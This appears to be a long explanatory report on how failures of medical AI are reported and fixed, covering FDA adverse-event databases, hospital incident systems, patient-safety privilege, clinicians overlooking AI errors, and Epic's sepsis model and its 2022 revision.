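Researchers also disagree about which devices to count. The set of 266 excludes blood glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning. Babic and colleagues, however, included 275 reports on one such meter, the Dario monitor. Nearly 30% of the reports Babic and colleagues counted may therefore concern a product that another team would not have counted as AI.

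### Faults that no single report can show

The law defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. This definition works for a broken scanner arm but badly for a device that outputs probabilities. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that is not evidence of a fault, because one in five patients given that probability should be healthy.

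Suppose, as Babic and colleagues do, that the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and only 30 have it. If the device were well calibrated, about 20 of the patients would be healthy, rather than 70. The fault is obvious from the whole group. But a doctor who saw only two or three of the 70 would have little reason to complain, because each would look like the one patient in five who is expected to be healthy despite an 80% estimate.

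Several of the best-known faults of medical AI are of this kind. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes changes after the developer has trained the model. In covariate shift, that relationship holds but the mix of patients changes. A tool built for hospitals in New York may also do worse in California, where different chronic conditions are common. In all these cases the software works as built, so no component has failed and no single patient's record reveals the problem. Pooling the reports might expose a cluster at one hospital, but not if every report omits the location.

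Bias is similarly hard to detect. If a device missed 5% of cancers in one ethnic group and 15% in another, each report of a missed cancer would look the same. Detecting the bias would require comparing error rates between the groups, but MAUDE records neither the correct results nor the number of patients tested. Babic and colleagues also describe a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody files a report about it because no one is hurt and the tool doesn't break.

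One proposal is for manufacturers to send the FDA a report every three months on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, along with checks of whether similar patients get similar results. It also calls for assessments of performance in different demographic groups. This would shift the work of finding faults in the devices from individual doctors to manufacturers, which are better placed to compare large numbers of patients.

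### User errors filed as device errors

Under the reporting rules, a user's mistake can contribute to a reportable event, but the event-type field has no category for it, so the manufacturer has to choose malfunction, injury or death. Someone who analyses the database by event type will attribute the mistake to the device unless they also read the narrative.

Babic and colleagues found many cases of human error among the reports coded as algorithmic malfunctions. One Dario user got a wrong reading from an expired test strip, and the report appears as a malfunction. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, which analyses blood flow to the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the result was a false negative. The report is classed as an injury, although HeartFlow's investigation blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.

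A manufacturer can also make the opposite error and blame the user for a weakness in its design. In five of the 266 reports, people having a heart attack had used a consumer heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. One of them delayed going to hospital. The manufacturer called these use errors because the device was labelled as unable to detect heart attacks. The label was accurate, but the misunderstanding was predictable, and a clearer message on the screen might have prevented it. Use problems made up only 18 of the 266 reports (7%), but 10 of them involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems.

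### What a developer can learn from a report

A MAUDE report contains coded fields and a written narrative but not the scan or other raw data, so an engineer cannot rerun the case from it. It also lacks a corrected answer to train on. The manufacturer may have more information in its own complaint files, particularly if its software stores each input and output.

A report can still show that a type of failure exists. Many complaints about the bioMérieux system seem to stem from gaps in its library of known microbes, which suggests adding the missing profiles. A platform that sends patients' heart data to clinicians had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people, which is enough to justify testing for this failure whatever its rate.

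It is harder to tell whether reports lead to changes. Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. A recall can mean a software fix or new instructions as well as removal from the market. Only 52 of the 903 devices had any report in MAUDE. Of the recalled devices, 22 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice in any of 18 European countries, so something else probably prompted those recalls, perhaps the manufacturer's own testing.

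Recalls were much more common among devices with both kinds of record: manufacturers had recalled eight of those 16. Problems of use were the most common type among the 43 recalled devices, affecting 12. These associations do not show that the reports caused the recalls, and the study did not examine whether anyone retrained a model. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received a new software version, but a new version does not necessarily contain a new model.

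### Retraining a cleared device

A chatbot developer can retrain its model whenever it likes. The maker of a cleared device generally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining often qualifies. Since December 2022, US law has offered a way round this, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the three parts of a plan:

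- a description of each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the change
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

For the software that flags brain bleeds, the plan might allow the company to retrain the model on scans from additional hospitals. In the protocol, the company would describe how it will collect and label those scans, which separate scans it will use for testing, and how many bleeds the new version must catch without raising more false alarms. If the new version meets every condition, the company records the change in its own quality system and can release the new version without returning to the FDA. If the new version misses a target or the company departs from the protocol, the plan no longer covers the change. The company must then work out whether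 it needs a new submission, and in most cases it will.

User reports can prompt retraining under such a plan. The FDA allows a change if the plan lists it and the company follows the agreed methods, whatever prompted the change. If radiologists complained that the software kept missing small bleeds in patients with old head injuries, the company could collect more such scans and retrain the software, provided its plan allowed this. It could also write a trigger into the protocol, such as a review after ten confirmed misses of the same kind. But the plan only permits the company to make changes, so a radiologist cannot use it to demand a repair. A plan that covered only retraining would also not allow a repair that required a new type of input, such as the patient's earlier scans.

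The plans are optional, and manufacturers were slow to adopt them. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* cites an early count of about three dozen authorised devices that had a plan. The FDA issued the current version of its guidance in August 2025. Its *CDRH New* (2026) lists a page of hypothetical case examples added in October 2026.

### Changes to monitoring in 2026

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is to replace MAUDE and the agency's other report databases and publish reports in real time instead of in batches. The FDA planned to move device reports to AEMS by the end of May. In June, Chen wrote in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (2026) that the move had taken place, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE for that month's figures. The new platform makes reports easier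 to find and compare, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that it does not change what companies have to submit. A drifting model is therefore no more likely to generate a report than before. Chen also points out that AEMS has no denominator for calculating how often problems occur.

In a letter of 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a petition to exempt several types of radiology AI, under certain conditions, from the 510(k) process, which checks devices before sale. The agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. A Federal Register notice on exempting such devices followed in September.

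The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, asked for comments on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), one option is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and to rely more on monitoring once it is in use. The discussion paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. If the FDA did rely more on monitoring, reports of individual malfunctions would be a poor safeguard. Manufacturers or hospitals would have to check samples of the device's answers against what later happened to the patients, and count how often doctors used the device.

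## Hospital incident reports about AI

Many of the AI tools that clinicians use to draft text, such as notes, summaries and replies to patients, are not regulated as medical devices, so their failures mostly don't appear in MAUDE. The usual place to report them is the hospital's incident-reporting software, where staff record medication errors, falls, equipment faults and near misses for a safety team to review.

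Suppose a patient's notes say "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A model drafts the discharge summary and expands the abbreviation to "multiple sclerosis". A doctor signs the summary, and a nurse spots the mistake before the patient goes home.

### From the ward to the safety team

A nurse filing an incident report chooses a category and describes what happened. If the form has no category for AI, the nurse will probably choose something like "documentation error", which groups the report with those about typing and dictation mistakes. If the nurse doesn't know that a model wrote the draft, the safety team may well attribute the error to the doctor.

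Some hospitals have added an AI flag to their incident report forms. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes how Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a flag for safety events that involve an algorithm and has opened an inbox for other problems. Clinicians who understand AI help review the reports and work with the people responsible for each tool to find the cause.

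MedStar Health, another American hospital group, has a similar option in its incident system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its centre for human factors, called this "a weak solution" that won't catch much, because staff who run into a safety problem often don't connect it with the AI behind it. They may blame something else, in which case they won't flag the AI.

*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), covers the chat tools that staff use for clinical care and documentation at the VA, which runs a national network of hospitals. The OIG found no AI-specific mechanism for reporting safety events related to AI-generated documentation, and little coordination with the VA's patient safety centre. VA leaders had likened the chat tools to search engines and stressed each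 user's responsibility.

### Patient safety organisations and legal privilege

The hospital can also send the nurse's report to a patient safety organisation (PSO), an outside body that collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. One hospital might see "MS" expanded wrongly once in a year, while a PSO might see 30 cases and, if the reports named the product, notice that they all came from the same one.

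The federal rule on these organisations, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008), makes reporting to them voluntary, confidential and privileged. Privilege means that, with a few exceptions, nobody can use the material as evidence in court or professional disciplinary proceedings. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it without permission risks a civil fine.

The privilege covers "patient safety work product", which here would include the nurse's report and the hospital's analysis of the cause, if the hospital prepared them for the PSO. The hospital therefore can't simply forward its file to the company that made the tool. One exception listed in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, allows a hospital to share material about an FDA-regulated product with the FDA and with companies that have to report to it. The maker of software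 that detects brain bleeds would qualify, but the developer of a general-purpose model that drafts summaries usually would not.

The privilege does not extend to the patient's medical record or to other original records, which contain most of what an engineer would need.

| What the hospital holds | Privileged? | May the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's notes and the faulty summary | No | Yes, if privacy law and the contract allow it |
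| The tool's routine logs of prompts and outputs | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The nurse's report and the hospital's analysis, prepared for the PSO | Yes | Only under an exception, such as the one for FDA-regulated products |
| A version of that report with identifying details removed | Not after the hospital discloses it | Yes |

US law therefore restricts sharing the hospital's account of the failure much more than sharing the evidence of it. The hospital could send the vendor the original notes, the draft and the model version as an ordinary support request. But that request would not be privileged, and a patient's lawyer might later obtain it. This gives a cautious hospital a reason to tell the vendor very little, even if it reports everything to the PSO.

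The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. It advises American hospitals to treat unsafe AI recommendations, biased outputs and sharp drops in performance after an update as patient safety events. Hospitals would record these events in their incident systems and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a patient safety organization (PSO) or another independent body. Reporting would be voluntary and "blinded", meaning that people learning from a report would not know which hospital it came from.

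Blinding should make hospitals more willing to report, but it makes failures harder to fix, because a developer who receives a blinded report cannot ask the hospital for the prompt or the source notes. The guidance separately advises hospitals to set up a process for telling vendors about adverse events and persistent errors, which partly makes up for this. However, the guidance is addressed to hospitals and does not require vendors to investigate or reply.

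### ECRI's channel for AI errors

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates patient safety problems, offers a more direct route to the manufacturer. Its Problem Reporting Network has accepted confidential reports about medical devices and technology, free of charge, since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI expanded the network to cover AI errors, including near misses and errors by tools that are not medical devices, such as chatbots.

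If the nurse reported the wrong diagnosis to ECRI, its clinical and engineering experts would triage and investigate the report, then tell the nurse what they had found. If they identified a safety risk, ECRI would issue a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators, describing the problem and recommending ways to reduce the risk. However, it cannot force a manufacturer to change anything. This is the only hospital channel described here where the reporter is promised an answer.

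ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed to be incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. None of these figures is an error rate, because the survey has no count of total AI outputs. The 35% may be the most informative figure, since many of these respondents are responsible for knowing what goes wrong in their hospitals. ECRI points out that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

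### Pennsylvania's search for AI

For *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority searched the state's database of patient safety events and found very few reports that named AI as a cause or contributing factor. In one kind of case, AI misread an image. In another, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to identify an urgent finding.

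In most of the reports in the limited sample, AI had caught a problem or been used to try to prevent one. For example, it had detected findings that a person had missed on a scan, or warned that a patient was about to get out of bed, although staff often couldn't get there before the patient fell.

The Authority warns that it may be missing many AI failures, so these results do not necessarily show that AI prevents far more harm than it causes. Reporters may leave out the word "AI" and the product's name, or not know that the software they used contains AI. They may also follow a poor recommendation whose effects nobody recognises until much later. The search method probably adds to the imbalance, because staff who receive an AI alarm know that AI was involved and mention it, but they have no alarm to mention when a tool misses a tumour.

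The Authority now asks reporters to write "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the narrative, name the software or device, and describe the full context, the contributing factors and the outcome. This would make AI reports easier to find, but it would not help staff who never learn that a model was involved.

### Whether clinicians notice the errors

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a trial in a children's emergency department that tested almost exactly the mistake in the nurse's case. Doctors reviewed 58 discharge documents drafted by a model and edited 48 of them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A wrong expansion can look like ordinary medical language, so it may be harder to notice than an invented detail about a child the doctor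 has just seen. The missed errors were not necessarily dangerous, since reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the trial's 117 final records, 59 of which were written without AI.

If doctors caught 27% of wrong expansions, as in this trial, and reported 6% of those, which is the median reporting rate for drug reactions, an incident system would receive about 16 reports for every 1,000 errors. The real number could be lower, because a doctor who has corrected a draft may see nothing left to report.

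Other experiments also found that clinicians miss AI errors. Ratwani described simulations in which doctors used AI drafts to answer patients' messages, and 75% missed an error in the draft. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) discusses a study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, now an old model. They did no better when the stakes were higher, and 13% detected none. In a randomised trial that Ashoo also describes, doctors with 20 hours of AI training were 76% accurate when they saw erroneous advice from a model, compared with 90% for a control group. These studies measure different things, and the low detection rate for junior clinicians may not apply to experienced specialists.

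In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether seeing patients' outcomes corrects doctors' mistaken trust in AI. They ran two online experiments with 223 doctors, each of whom saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

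In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

The doctors' choices made the false labels look accurate. At those average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To find the error, a doctor had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. A hospital that acts on a faulty AI classification could produce the same misleading evidence, and its staff would see no reason to file a report.

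In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Vinas and colleagues caution that the task was artificial. The doctors had no medical history and no knowledge of the disease, so some may reasonably have deferred to a system they assumed someone had validated. They might have been quicker to question it in their own specialty.

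### What reporters stand to lose

Clinicians who do notice an error have reasons not to report it. They can delete a wrong sentence from a draft in seconds but need minutes to fill in an incident form. Health professionals also gave lack of time as one of their main reasons for not reporting drug reactions.

Blame is a particular problem with AI drafts because a clinician usually approves them. When a nurse reports a wrong diagnosis in an AI-drafted summary, the report also implicates the doctor who signed it. Some staff fear retaliation even when no AI is involved. In an inspection of the VA's health system in Fayetteville, Arkansas, the VA Office of Inspector General recommended steps to reduce employees' fear of retaliation and increase their confidence in reporting safety concerns.

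Staff also have little reason to report a problem if nothing seems to happen afterwards. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority describes a case, not involving AI, in which a report led to a quick fix. At about 10 p.m. one Sunday, a nurse noticed that a pager wasn't receiving heart-monitor alarms. The nurse sent test pages, found that every nurse's pager on the unit had failed, and reported it. The fault affected the whole hospital, and engineers had fixed it by 12:30 a.m. There is no equally simple test for an AI tool, and a nurse who reports a bad summary may never learn whether anyone changed the tool. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that hospitals also gain no particular benefit from sharing what they find, and that insurers rarely pay for the systems needed to monitor AI continuously.

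Legal liability gives doctors a further reason to be careful about disagreeing with AI. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had correctly flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer, according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. When the AI had missed the problem too, the figures were 50.0% and 63.5%, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

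If real juries behave the same way, doctors may order another scan whenever AI flags something, even when they think the flag is wrong. Fewer false alarms would then be recorded as disagreements with the AI. Unless privilege protected it, a written report that the AI was wrong could also become awkward evidence if the AI later proved right.

Information about the AI's mistakes seems to help the doctor. When jurors in the brain-bleed case learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share who sided with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, according to AZmed. Radiologists as a group would therefore benefit from good data on false alarms, although each has reasons not to report one.

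The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants responsibility for harm from clinical AI to be divided among doctors, developers and health systems, under a framework it set out in October (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. At present, contracts can shift liability from developers to doctors and hospitals. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Ratwani fears that AI vendors will copy the makers of electronic health records,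 whose contracts typically leave hospitals liable. A vendor with such a contract has less financial reason to look for errors or ask hospitals about them.

The proposed protection would make it safer for doctors to admit that they followed bad advice. It would help nurses less, because their main worries are more likely to be the time a report takes and how a colleague will react.

### Whether any report has led to retraining

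There appears to be no published case of a developer retraining a model because of a hospital incident report, and so no public evidence that a model retrained for this reason did better. Vendors may have retrained models this way privately.

The closest example began with a study at NYU Langone, a New York health system. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, trainee doctors edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries, and senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the notes that had started as AI drafts. NYU Langone responded by linking every fact in a summary to its source. This should make errors easier to catch, but it does not retrain the model.

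Retraining would also require more cooperation, because the company that sells a summary tool has often built it on another company's model. The nurse's report would have to pass through the hospital and the vendor before it reached anyone who could change the model's parameters.

Hospitals can make some use of the reports without that cooperation. MedStar is working towards regular tests of its AI tools, modelled on one by the Leapfrog Group, a hospital-safety nonprofit. In the Leapfrog test, hospitals enter orders for fictitious patients and check whether their software warns of dangerous orders. A similar test of AI tools could include a case based on the nurse's report, with a fictitious patient who has mitral stenosis and whose notes say only "MS". The hospital could rerun the case after every update and, if the tool still wrote "multiple sclerosis", send the vendor an example that involves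 no real patient.

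## The Epic sepsis model: a hospital's findings and the vendor's revision

A hospital can also test an AI tool on its own patients' records, without waiting for anyone to file a report. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital group, did this with an Epic Systems program that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, cites an estimate that one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. At the time, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's health-record software.

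### How the model worked

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It used about 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital visits, as Epic's Emily Barey told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*. The model gave each input a fixed weight and turned the weighted sum into a risk score from 0 to 100.

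The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the threshold for an alert, according to MedCity News (2021). A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms. The alert appeared in the health record staff were already using and didn't have to interrupt them. MetroHealth, a hospital group in Cleveland, showed the alert to a team of emergency doctors and pharmacists.

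Epic's customers had more access to the model than outsiders did, so the common criticism that it is a black box is only partly right. The Michigan researchers objected that vendors' evidence was in "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and all the inputs, and that its customer website gave accuracy figures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But even a hospital that had the formula needed someone to compare the model's scores with what happened to its patients to learn how well the model worked on them.

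### What Michigan found

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published that comparison in JAMA Internal Medicine. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was the hospital's threshold and within the range Epic recommended.

*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the US government institute that funded the research, gives the number of sepsis cases and the number the tool missed. The approximate figures below follow from those counts and the study's percentages.

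| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,100 | about 6,900 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,800 | about 31,500 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model triggered an alert in 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and no alert in 83% of the other stays (its specificity). Because sepsis is uncommon, the alerts in the remaining 17% of stays without sepsis outnumbered the correct alerts by about seven to one. The positive predictive value, the chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis, was only 12%. The negative predictive value, the chance that a patient without an alert did not have sepsis, was 95%. This is barely better than having no model, because 93% of all stays were free of sepsis.

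All four figures depend on the threshold, so the researchers also measured the model's discrimination, its ability to give higher scores to patients who develop sepsis. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

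The model sent alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that if staff had re-examined patients each time the score passed 6, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US public health agency, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

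A second Michigan study, from 2024, supports this explanation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the first version's accuracy was 87% when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay and 62% when they cut off the data earlier. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that this version did no better than chance when it had only the data from before any treatment or medical test.

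### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The objection also doesn't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

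In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. This appears to restate more favourably the researchers' own finding that the model caught only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians missed, since 183 is 7% of 2,552. The other 660 or so correct alerts would then have been for patients whose doctors had already recognised the sepsis.

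Epic had better evidence from a randomised trial at MetroHealth. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes how the trial assigned 598 emergency patients to care with the alerts either active or silenced. According to Barey, patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour faster when staff saw the alerts. The two studies are compatible, because a mediocre warning can still speed up treatment if someone is ready to respond to it. Michigan measured how well the scores ranked patients across whole hospital stays, while MetroHealth measured what happened when a prepared team acted on them in an emergency department.

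### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported the main changes, based on company documents, and later evaluations added more detail.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted sum with fixed weights | Many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it |
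| Inputs | About 50, including medication orders | 66, chosen from 900 candidates, with less reliance on antibiotic orders |
| Definition of sepsis | Billing codes, with onset when a clinician intervened | Sepsis-3, an international standard that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction |
| Local data | Hospitals could adjust the alert threshold | Epic recommends training on the hospital's own records before use |

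*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained Epic's model locally. They matched Epic's inputs to the equivalent entries in their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient visits from early 2023. For an FDA-cleared device, such retraining would often require a new submission or a plan agreed in advance. The training used patients' records and whether each patient met the definition of sepsis, but did not use doctors' complaints about false alarms.

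The new definition still depends partly on doctors' judgment. Researchers usually identify suspected infection under Sepsis-3 from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If nobody suspects an infection and the patient never gets either, researchers will count that patient as free of sepsis.

### Tests of the revised version

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made the best comparison of the two versions in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong had also led the 2021 study. At four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth, the new version triggered the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. Across 227,091 hospital visits, the new version did better on every measure at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to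 catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

This is strong evidence that the model improved, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. All four systems had trained the new version on local data, and the study tested it against the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic had built it to predict. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers such early scores unreliable. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. False alarms remained common. A hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would occur within 12 hours.

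The model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the locally trained version silently on 198,494 visits and found 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3 but only 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under the Medicare-based definition. When they included only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the Sepsis-3 AUC fell to 0.75. The new version may therefore still get some of its accuracy from doctors' suspicions.

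Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, they got an AUC of 0.86. But staff don't know which score will be the highest. When the researchers judged scores throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Michigan's 2021 figure of 0.63 was for whole stays, so it should be compared with 0.86 rather than 0.62.

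For years, many patients did not benefit from the revision. In August 2025, according to Epic's figures, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the old version caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in those departments.

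### Did the findings cause the revision?

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper, and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. If Epic's starting date is right, the paper did not prompt the project, but it could have influenced the remaining 14 months or more of work.

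The changes closely match the criticisms. Singh had objected to the billing codes and to a sepsis onset time that depended on clinicians' actions, and Epic changed its definition of sepsis and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. But Epic had other reasons to make these changes. The Sepsis-3 definition dates from 2016, and Epic says doctors from leading healthcare organisations helped it choose the definition. Epic gave a general reason for the upgrade, to improve the software. STAT (2022) wrote that the revision followed STAT's own investigations of the model, but this too establishes only the order of events.

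In 2026 an Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health-technology journalist, more specifically that the local training features were designed to address differences in performance between hospitals. Independent researchers had documented such differences. A 2023 study, for example, found that the old version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic could also have learned of them from its customers.

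Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems documents cause by connecting users' reports to specific faults and dated fixes. Epic appears to have published nothing comparable. Michigan's data ended in October 2019, so the hospital could have shared early results with Epic before February 2021, but there appears to be no public record that it did.

### A comparison with companies nobody had named

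A study of face-analysis software offers a comparison group, which the Epic case lacks. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested how often products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged the gender of parliamentarians in photographs. The errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

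Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test that August and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% |

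All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, while Kairos and Amazon still misclassified 22.5% and 31.4% of these women, respectively. The auditors had not released their photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained on them.

If the whole industry had been improving for other reasons, such as better training data, the companies the audit did not name should have had similarly low error rates. Their much higher rates make it more plausible that the audit prompted the improvements. Without these companies for comparison, the 2018 results would have been open to the same doubt as Epic's revision.

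The comparison is still weak evidence of causation. Nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so they may also have improved since then, from even higher error rates. There were only five companies, and the auditors didn't assign them to the two groups at random. Kairos was also not a clean control, because its chief executive had publicly discussed the first audit. The study also can't separate the effect of naming companies publicly from the effect of warning them privately. IBM already had updated results to show when the audit came out.

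A similar test for Epic would have needed to compare its sepsis model with rival companies' models on the same patients, before and after the Michigan paper. If Epic's model had improved faster than the others, that would have suggested that the criticism had an effect.

### What complaints could not have shown

If Michigan's doctors had instead reported missed cases individually, at the rate of about 6% at which doctors report drug reactions, Epic would have received roughly 100 reports over the ten months. Epic could not have told from these whether the model had missed 100 cases or 1,709, or how many it had caught.

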